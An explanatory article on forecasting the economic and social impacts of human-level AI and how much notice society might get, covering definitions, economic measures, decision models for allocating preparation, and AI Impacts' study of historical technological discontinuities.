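# Forecasting the social and economic impacts of human-level AI, and how much notice society might get

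## What is being forecast, and where did these questions come from?

Human-level AI can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well as they do it. Forecasts of its social and economic impacts estimate how it would affect growth, jobs, wages and political power, and how long beforehand anyone could see the change coming. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters now work on these estimates, but few people did in the mid-2010s. Many of the questions took their present shape at AI Impacts, a small research project that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. Grace then worked part-time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A targeted donation paid for a sturdier version of the project's site, according to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website*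 (2015).

Five of the project's founding questions bear on society and the economy:

- How fast will AI develop, especially as it nears human level?
- How much notice should society expect of disruptive change?
- What would human-level AI do to the economy?
- Which technical paths to it are plausible?
- Do today's choices affect how things turn out in the long run?

AI Impacts also asked what goals such AI would tend to pursue, which is a question for AI safety research more than for economics.

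Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, gave two reasons for attempting these forecasts. The first was that the details affect how people should prepare. People with seven years to prepare should act differently from people with seventy, and a transition that lasts a week calls for different plans from one that lasts a decade. The second was that evidence can improve the forecasts. Researchers can track progress in parts of AI, estimate how much computing a human brain does, and measure how much extra labour adds to software progress. The argument depends mostly on the second reason, since hardly anyone would dispute the first.

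The project therefore split its large questions into small ones that a few people could answer. Early work compared the brain with supercomputers to judge when hardware would be powerful enough for something as complex, and searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps. Some of the small answers together helped address larger questions. Asked in AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) which of the project's work mattered most for preventing a catastrophe, Grace pointed to a page of arguments about whether progress might be fast at around human level.

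AI Impacts wrote for researchers, for philanthropists who fund research on AI, and for policy-makers whose decisions depend on what they expect of it. Much of the known money came from donors who already worried about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) lists a grant of $49,310 from a safety research programme. Davey's *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (2017) notes that Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded that programme. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also gave $32,000 directly in 2016, according to its *AI Impacts* (2017), and some years later recommended $620,000 over two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $450,000 by July 2022. AI Impacts' published list of backers includes no leading AI developer, though it also mentions private donors without naming them. Donors who fear a catastrophe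 have an interest in how much warning there would be, which may be why speed and notice take up more of the founding list of questions than wages do.

### Human-level, high-level and transformative AI

AI Impacts (2014) defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. "Approximately" leaves some cases unclear, such as whether machines are human-level at cutting hair if they replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. AI Impacts thought it would miss the point to say AI had fallen short because a few diners insisted on human waiters, since a handful of holdouts changes little. Definitions also differ on whether the AI must do physical work or only the kind a person can do at a computer.

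Cost makes the biggest difference for economics. A machine that could do everything a person does, but cost ten billion dollars a year to run, would be human-level in one sense but wouldn't threaten anyone's job. AI Impacts therefore separated human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost". The first matters for how people would react to such a machine and whether it could do serious harm, while the second matters for employment and growth. The expensive version could plausibly arrive years before the cheap one, yet people often imagine the two as a single event, as Grace argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015).

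Grace also objected to the term because machines do not gain human skills evenly. By the time an AI had all of them, it would be far better than humans at many, as computers in 2015 already were at arithmetic. A good part of the disruption could therefore come before an AI met the definition, while it still lacked a few human skills.

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption. The definition is explicit about cost, and it is very demanding because it covers every task.

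Transformative AI drops the comparison with people and looks at consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways:

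- by doing everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people;
- by driving the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

An AI that excelled at biology but was very poor at most other things could be transformative without being human-level. Consultants and governments use "transformative" for much smaller changes, which makes it easy to underrate the change meant here. Coefficient Giving published *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* largely to correct that impression. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They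 proposed separate levels and used historical examples to contrast them. Nuclear weapons changed one domain irreversibly, electricity changed most of daily life, and the industrial revolution changed the course of economic growth.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Alongside HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The two dates ought to be closer together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

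Nobody knows what explains the 69-year gap. The respondents who got the occupation question had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have thought more about physical work, or answered about adoption although the question asked about feasibility. That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore means little unless readers know which question the experts answered.

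### What economists would measure

Until recently, nearly all useful mental work came from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to scale. Grace wrote in *AI* (2026) that AI industrialises the supply of this work. If that is right, the effects should show up in four standard measures.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is how fast that value rises after inflation. Small differences in the growth rate compound. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, at 3% in about 23, and at 30% in under three.

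Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of growth that more workers and more equipment do not explain. Economists get it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours worked)

Total factor productivity (TFP) rises when an economy gets more out of the people and machines it has. TFP growth is calculated by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. If output and capital both grow by 3%, hours worked grow by 1%, and 40% of income goes to capital and 60% to labour, then capital accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points of TFP growth. The distinction between GDP and TFP matters for AI because a boom in building data centres raises GDP at once, as investment, even if no firm has yet become more efficient. Because TFP growth is what remains after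 the subtraction, it includes any errors in measuring output, capital or labour.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. It can fall while pay rises. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and total wages rise from 60 to 90, workers earn 50% more, but their share falls from 60% to 45%. So a forecast that AI will reduce the labour share does not imply that workers will be poorer.

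Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. People who lose their jobs and stop looking no longer count as unemployed, so if AI put many people out of work for good, participation would fall, but the unemployment rate might show little lasting change.

### Notice for whom, and of what

Notice is the time between when a group can see that a disruptive change is coming and when the change happens. The amount of notice affects which preparations are worth starting now. It differs among AI laboratories, outside specialists, governments and the general public because they see different things. It also depends on whether the change is a new capability or the economic effect of that capability.

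A hypothetical example shows both distinctions. In January, a laboratory's staff realise that the model they will finish in June will be able to do most bookkeeping. Outside specialists work this out from published trends in April. A government testing body learns of it in May, and the public hears in July, when the product goes on sale. Two years later, bookkeepers start to lose their jobs. The laboratory had five months' notice of the capability, the specialists two, the government one and the public none, but even the public had two years' notice of the job losses.

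The laboratories probably have the greatest advantage over outsiders in tracking how AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues argue that the laboratories are best placed to do this, that competition makes them reluctant to share what they find, and that outsiders who rely on indirect signals would do far worse.

Estimates of how much AI already speeds up coding vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, relies on surveys that Anthropic, an AI developer, ran among its own employees. The employees' estimate of their own speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. One of the forecasters settled on 2, partly because they suspected that employees exaggerate, and treated 1.04, from an outside study, as roughly a lower bound.

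Specialists also revise their views quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters from the same group brought forward their median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. One moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the other from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some company researchers they respect expected AI research to be automated sooner than they did.

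Governments do some monitoring of their own. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, both evaluate AI systems. Official reporting is slower. The International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 as an annual publication, but it needed two updates before the year ended.

The AI Futures forecasters predicted in 2025 that AI would become much more salient to the public. They call this their biggest error so far because the survey they chose to measure salience showed no change, though they suspect it was a poor measure. The order in which the four groups notice is not fixed, either. A translator who stops getting commissions may understand what is happening well before a labour ministry finds it in the statistics.

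Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside one company; firms then build it into products and routines; and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. In American factories, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first adoption. If AI followed that pattern, policymakers would have a long further period to prepare for its effects on jobs after the capability arrived. They would not have that long to prepare for security threats, because an AI that is good at cyberattacks can do damage before most firms have found a use for it. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, though, because software doesn't require rebuilding factories and capable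 AI could help firms adopt it.

As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, a leading model could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time, according to measurements cited by Sarma and colleagues. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. For software at least, the old question of whether capable AI is decades away is out of date. The question of which path leads to human-level AI has also narrowed, since progress this far has come from large trained models rather than emulations of human brains. But no system yet does nearly all the work people do, and in mid-2026 the AI Futures forecasters still placed the automated coder in the future, around mid-2027 on one of their simpler extrapolations. The original questions about the economy,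 and about how much notice remains before the largest effects, are still open.

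## Why does the amount of notice change what should be done now?

Anyone preparing for human-level AI today has limited time and money, and the best use of them depends partly on what other people will do later. Grace built an argument on this point:

1. Some things need doing before human-level AI arrives, such as finding ways to control it.
2. If many people expect it soon, somebody will probably do the most important of these things. A person who does them now may only replace someone who would have done them later, and may do them badly, because it is hard to see so far ahead what is needed.
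3. That person should therefore choose valuable work with a long lead time. Examples are building institutions, steering AI research in another direction, technical work that many people can't share out among themselves, and finding ways to get a clear warning sooner.
4. If few people ever expect it, nobody else will step in, and those few should do the most important work themselves.
5. Less than a year of one person's work could shift the best guess about how surprising the arrival will be, and few people have tried. That research may be worth more than acting on present guesses.

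Grace did not claim the argument was conclusive. It depends mostly on step 2, which could fail in two ways. People might see the change coming and do nothing, or they might see it too late to do the work in question. If a job takes three years and everyone learns of the need for it one year ahead, it won't be finished in time, even if they all want it done. Whether a given amount of notice is enough therefore depends on how long the work takes.

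### A charity with two projects

Suppose a charity can pay for one of two projects. The slow one trains officials to understand AI. It takes four years and is worth 10 units of benefit if it finishes before human-level AI arrives. No one else will fund it. The urgent one develops a way to shut down AI systems that misbehave. It is quick and worth 8 units, but if the public has a year's notice, other funders will pay for it and the charity's money will add nothing.

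The charity thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI is more than four years away. If p is the chance of public notice, then:

value of the slow project = 0.5 × 10 = 5

value of the urgent project = 8 × (1 − p)

The two are equal at p = 0.375. Below that the charity should fund the urgent project, and above it the slow one.

The same method can be used to estimate the value of research on notice. Suppose the charity's best guess is p = 0.4, so it would fund the slow project, which has an expected value of 5 units against 4.8 for the alternative. Suppose also that a study of past technologies would move its estimate to either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. At 0.6 the charity would still fund the slow project and get 5 units, while at 0.2 it would switch and get 6.4. The average is 5.7, so the study is worth 0.7 units, or 14% of what the grant would have achieved without it. Knowing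 for certain whether the public would have notice would be worth 1.8 units, which is the most that any research on p could be worth here. A study that could only move the estimate to 0.38 or 0.42 would be worth nothing, because the charity would fund the slow project either way.

The date also matters. If the charity put the chance of having more than four years at 80%, the slow project would be worth 8 and the urgent one could never beat it, so the charity could ignore notice. At 30%, the slow project would be worth 3 and the choice would flip at p = 0.625.

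### Working early or working late

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the reasons for working on a danger now with the reasons for waiting. The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one safety method may find that the danger came from a different part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

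Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing a field's direction, improving an organisation and building a person's skills all do more good the sooner they happen. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure of this argument. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. That advice relied on having time, and Ord cited a survey in which the median expert put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040.

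But AI might come much sooner than the median date. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this favours more direct work now, because only people already at work can help if AI comes early, while many others will have joined them if it comes late. A simple model compares the value of a little extra work aimed at each case:

value(soon) / value(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

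Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of total work adds the same chance of success, so an extra unit of work is less valuable when the total is larger. One more researcher, for example, would add about ten times as much to a team of ten as to a team of a hundred.

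Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in 20 to 70 years, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the earlier case, and that the later case would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so on these estimates extra work on the earlier case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less likely.

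The amount of notice affects the result through r, the work ratio. If early AI came with plenty of public warning, more people would start working on it, and the advantage of working on it now would shrink. Using the lowest estimate of the ratio, 1.4 instead of 10, would reduce the result from 3.3 to 0.46 and reverse the advice. The 3.3 is better read as an illustration than as a measurement, because each number is based on only five to eight guesses, all from one institute.

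Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that 1% more effort now leaves the field 1% larger from then on. In this model, the benefit depends on how much work each problem has already had, rather than on when the deadline falls. The estimates gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

Both models start with a low probability of AI within 20 years, but that estimate has changed. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. On that forecast, arrival within 20 years is more likely than not, which pushes the first ratio above 1. If the other estimates still held, both models would now favour work on early arrival. They probably don't all hold, because many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

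Even so, Ord thinks some people should continue their slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for AI. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives early is more concrete and more neglected, but still recommended a balanced portfolio.

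The balance also depends on what a person can contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover in the 2027 case. Funders can probably do more in the 2035 case, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Forethought also expects later arrival to be more gradual, which would give institutions more warning and leave less for people who worried early to add, as in Grace's second step. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an earlier formal model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded that it is probably better to spend more now.

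### Which questions would change a decision?

The charity's study was worth paying for only if its result could change the grant. The same test can rank the larger questions about AI's impact, how much notice society will get before it, and what paths could lead to it. A question ranks high if someone faces a decision soon, plausible answers point to different choices, and research could narrow the answers in time. The order below is a judgment, and it suits people deciding how to prepare in general.

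| Question | Decision that could depend on it | Would the answer change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Will others have notice in time, and act on it? | Whether people acting early take urgent or slow work | Often, and some of the research is cheap |
| Could human-level AI arrive before slow projects pay off? | Whether to start training, institutions and long research | Often, but forecasts are hard to narrow |
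| Will most workers lose pay or jobs? | Whether to redesign taxes and benefits that depend on wages | Yes, for governments |
| How long will firms take to adopt capable AI? | Whether those reforms can wait until job losses appear | Yes, if reform takes longer than adoption |
| Which technical path leads to human-level AI? | Which developers and equipment to watch | Less than it once did, as large trained models lead |
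| Will growth peak at 10% a year or at 30%? | Few that anyone faces now | Rarely |

The charity calculates that the date matters about as much as notice. Notice ranks higher because research seems more likely to help with it. Experts have disagreed about the date for years, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us. Some of the evidence on notice can already be collected, such as how often past technologies advanced suddenly without warning. Governments can also increase notice, for example by requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do. But a finance ministry doesn't choose between research grants, so it could reasonably put the question about workers first.

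In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out a much broader list of 21 questions under nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, concentration of power, relations between states, information, AI safety, human well-being and the transition itself. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average.

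Five of the 21 questions fall under growth, more than under any other heading. Several of the other questions would rate well in the table, including how AI will affect wages and employment, how it will interact with social safety nets, and how societies can prepare for sudden mass unemployment. The question of how people will find meaning once machines do the work would rate poorly, because few decisions depend on the answer yet.

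None of the 21 questions is about how much notice anyone will have. The three economists come closest in a 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which raises the problem of detecting a growth explosion early and proposes a public dashboard of indicators. The draft also argues that economists must start now because change will probably be slow at first and then sudden. This case for hurrying depends on an assumption about how much notice there will be. The 2025 version is closer to the ranking above because it has two questions devoted to the transition, while the draft's 16 included none.

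They differ partly because the agenda is meant to map a field for researchers, and a question can deserve study even if no decision depends on it directly. For example, finding out what would hold back growth would help show which kinds of human work stay scarce, and so what happens to wages.

### Objections

Early work may be wasted. If there were a 40% chance that the charity's urgent project tackled the wrong problem, it would be worth at most 4.8 units, and the slow project would be the better choice whatever the chance of notice. This is a good objection to doing specific research far ahead, but a much weaker one to building up money, trained people and political influence, which people can redirect once they know more. Cotton-Barratt also gave a reason to think people fear waste too much. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for a scenario with a 1% chance will almost certainly look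 foolish afterwards, even if the choice was sound.

It is also hard to predict what other people will do. There have been many public warnings. In January 2025, for example, the head of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Yet Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. The p in the charity's calculation should therefore be the chance that others notice *and* pay. If the chance of notice is 60% but funders respond only half the time, p is 0.3 and the charity should choose the urgent project. But if ten charities each expect the others to pay, the project will get no money. Funders can partly avoid that by telling each other their plans. They also only need to know whether p is above or below 0.375, and a wrong choice near that threshold loses little (0.2 units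 at p = 0.4).

Finally, some actions are worth taking however much notice there is. One participant in the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) argued that there is already more than enough evidence to start teaching the public about the danger, and that forecasts of dates cause panic and invite quibbling. If the charity had a third project worth 9 units in every case, it should fund that and skip the study. But a safe project worth 4 would still be a worse choice than the slow one, which is worth 5 on average whatever the chance of notice. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the Wiblin interview, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good as a planning mistake. A government might fairly disagree, because the slow project achieves nothing half the time and a government responsible for a whole population has more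 reason than a charity to guard against the worst case.

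## How often has technology jumped without warning?

The charity's choice between its two projects depended on how likely the public was to get notice of human-level AI. One way to estimate that chance is to look at other technologies. If they have nearly always improved steadily, people who follow trends in AI can expect some warning, but if they have often leapt ahead, following trends is less useful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, greatly expanded by 2020) tries to establish which pattern is closer to the truth.

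### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the procedure. The researchers chose something they could measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected past records. They judged whether the measure had been growing by a steady amount each year or by a steady percentage. Then they worked out how long the old rate would have taken to produce the latest improvement, and subtracted the time it really took:

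jump in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention has now raised it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. For measures that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers counted doublings instead of units.

They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a hundred or more "large". They also called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear break from a well-established trend, a check they added because old records are patchy.

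How far ahead of its trend a technology appears can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes grew by a steady percentage, it was around 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

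### The atomic bomb and the superconductor

The biggest jump since 1900 was in explosive power per unit of mass. Grace told Davey that this power doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons. The first nuclear weapons then doubled it more than eleven times. If each earlier doubling took at least 550 years, eleven doublings represent about 6,000 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a later estimate of about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 on other plausible readings of the trend.

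Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggested two reasons why nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Nuclear reactions release around a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of nuclear material to keep a chain reaction going, so engineers couldn't start with a weak one and improve it. One reader objected that the United States later built much smaller nuclear weapons, including one equal to only ten tons of TNT. Another replied that this weapon was also light, so its power per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

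The atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimated that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the nuclear figures cover the whole weapon, while the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

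Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, had a smaller jump. Between 1911 and the early 1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material did this rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to just under 30, and the leading theory seemed to rule out much higher temperatures. A new ceramic reached 35 kelvin in 1986, and another reached 93 in 1987. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the rise of 58 kelvin from 35 to 93 would have taken about 141 years, so the 1987 material was about 140 years ahead of the trend. Grace's earlier estimate, in the interview with Davey, was close to 100 years.

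### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events. Many of the jumps were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Year | Development | Measure | Jump in years |
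|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached | 227 |
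| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

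In 2017 Grace told Davey that big jumps were "fairly rare" and that the bomb was the only one worth well over a hundred years of progress. These results led Grace to conclude, in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), that big jumps were more common than that, though still not very common. A typical trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

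Most of the 88 jumps were in measures other than the technology's main purpose. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and these accounted for 73 jumps. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean, and these had two jumps, neither large. The Paris Gun fired shells to a record height because Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, but it was a poor weapon in most other respects.

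Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterward, and so less notice of whatever comes next. The faster pace may not last, though. Superconductors passed 130 kelvin within seven years of the first of the new ceramic superconductors, but the record at ordinary pressure then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

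### Jumps that people could see coming

A jump in performance need not surprise anyone. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liner a few years later. Planes got faster, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles across. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone following the speed and range of planes could have predicted this jump. Grace makes a similar point about missiles. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to do it was bound to beat every plane by a wide margin.

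The atomic bomb surprised most people, but some physicists had years of notice. Leo Szilard took out a secret patent in 1934, about eleven years before Hiroshima, and AI Impacts (2015) counted this as early action against a distant risk. Most physicists still thought such weapons impossible a few years before their use, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, but from about 1939 they began to accept that they were possible, which gave many of them six years' notice. The American government then spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP building the bomb in secret. Most people learned of it only when the United States destroyed Hiroshima, but could have had several years' notice without the secrecy. An AI developer that kept its best system to itself could likewise deprive the public of notice, even if its progress looked smooth from inside.

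Steady progress can surprise people too. A reader commenting on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an analysis by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, pointed out that coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. A count of jumps therefore doesn't directly show how likely the public is to get notice.

### What the method finds in AI

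AI Impacts applied the method to two kinds of AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In chess, the rating of the best program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes part of it to faster computers in the tests.

The other case was ImageNet, an annual competition to label photographs. Every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this was three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on how one expects error rates to fall. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) calls the same result a discontinuity. The two accounts differ mainly over how big a jump has to be to count as a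 discontinuity. Two years of earlier results are also barely enough to establish a trend.

A ten-year cutoff makes sense for pyramids and explosives but is too coarse for AI. If society would otherwise have had five years' notice of a dangerous capability, a four-year jump would leave it with one year, and the charity's slow project would fail. One of Sempere's readers imagined a secret American Manhattan Project for AI that had spent about $1 trillion on a single system when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. AI developers were already increasing their use of computing so quickly that this project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, which is too small a jump for AI Impacts' list.

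The game of Go is harder to classify. In 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion five games to none. The designer of a leading rival program had expected this to take another decade. But Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, found that a forecaster who extended the trend in 2011 had predicted superhuman play within a year of the right date. Much of the improvement also came from computing power. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, while a version with 48 processors and one graphics chip was perhaps only slightly better than earlier programs. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* records that AI Impacts had named Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check, but Go is not among the 38 trends.

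The time AI took to pass through the range of human ability is another measure of how much notice people had. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs needed about 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman. AI Impacts gives about 50 years for chess, but only three for image labelling to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Professional chess players therefore had decades more notice than someone paid to label photographs would have had. These cases are weak evidence about the large language models that now lead the field, because the chess data end in 2018 and the ImageNet data on image labelling end in 2012.

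### Is AI a special case?

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the 2020 counts, AI Impacts researchers examined arguments that AI progress is especially likely to jump. They found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open. Critics have doubted whether the historical cases are a fair comparison.

AI Impacts found its cases by asking people for examples of sudden progress, offering $50 to $500 for good ones, and searching the internet for pictures of abrupt graphs. Its finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump is therefore at best an upper limit on how common such trends are. Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter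 test, and put the yearly chance of a jump in technologies like those four at about 1%. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 2% that a given technology will have a large, robust jump in the next 20 years.

For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance that it ever has such a jump and a 2% chance each year if it does, which comes to about 10% over 20 years. Sempere admitted that there was no principled basis for the increase, and judged most of the 50 technologies after reading little more than their Wikipedia entries. An AI Impacts researcher replied that broad fields are likely to have a jump somewhere because they contain many technologies, though Sempere's data showed big jumps in 24% of both broad and narrow categories. If AI is a broad field, it is more useful to ask where a jump would happen, because a sudden improvement at diagnosing cancer would be much less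 worrying than one at predicting geopolitics.

A more theoretical argument against a jump is that progress should be smoother on the things people care about. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to make it, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since its power jumped but its cost-effectiveness apparently didn't. This is little comfort, though, because a single plane could now destroy a city, which mattered more to its inhabitants than the price per ton of TNT. An AI system could likewise offer its developer no better value for money than earlier systems and still give it a dangerous advantage.

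Software might also jump where other technologies can't, because a better algorithm needs no factory and anyone who has it can copy it at once. Chess gives this argument some support. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a modern chess program could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov on a personal computer sold in 1994, three years before IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. A lucky programmer could in principle have produced a large jump with software alone, but in practice programmers found the improvements gradually. AI Impacts argues that a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse and already on every machine. Copying therefore wouldn't cause a jump in AI's abilities, though it would make one more disruptive.

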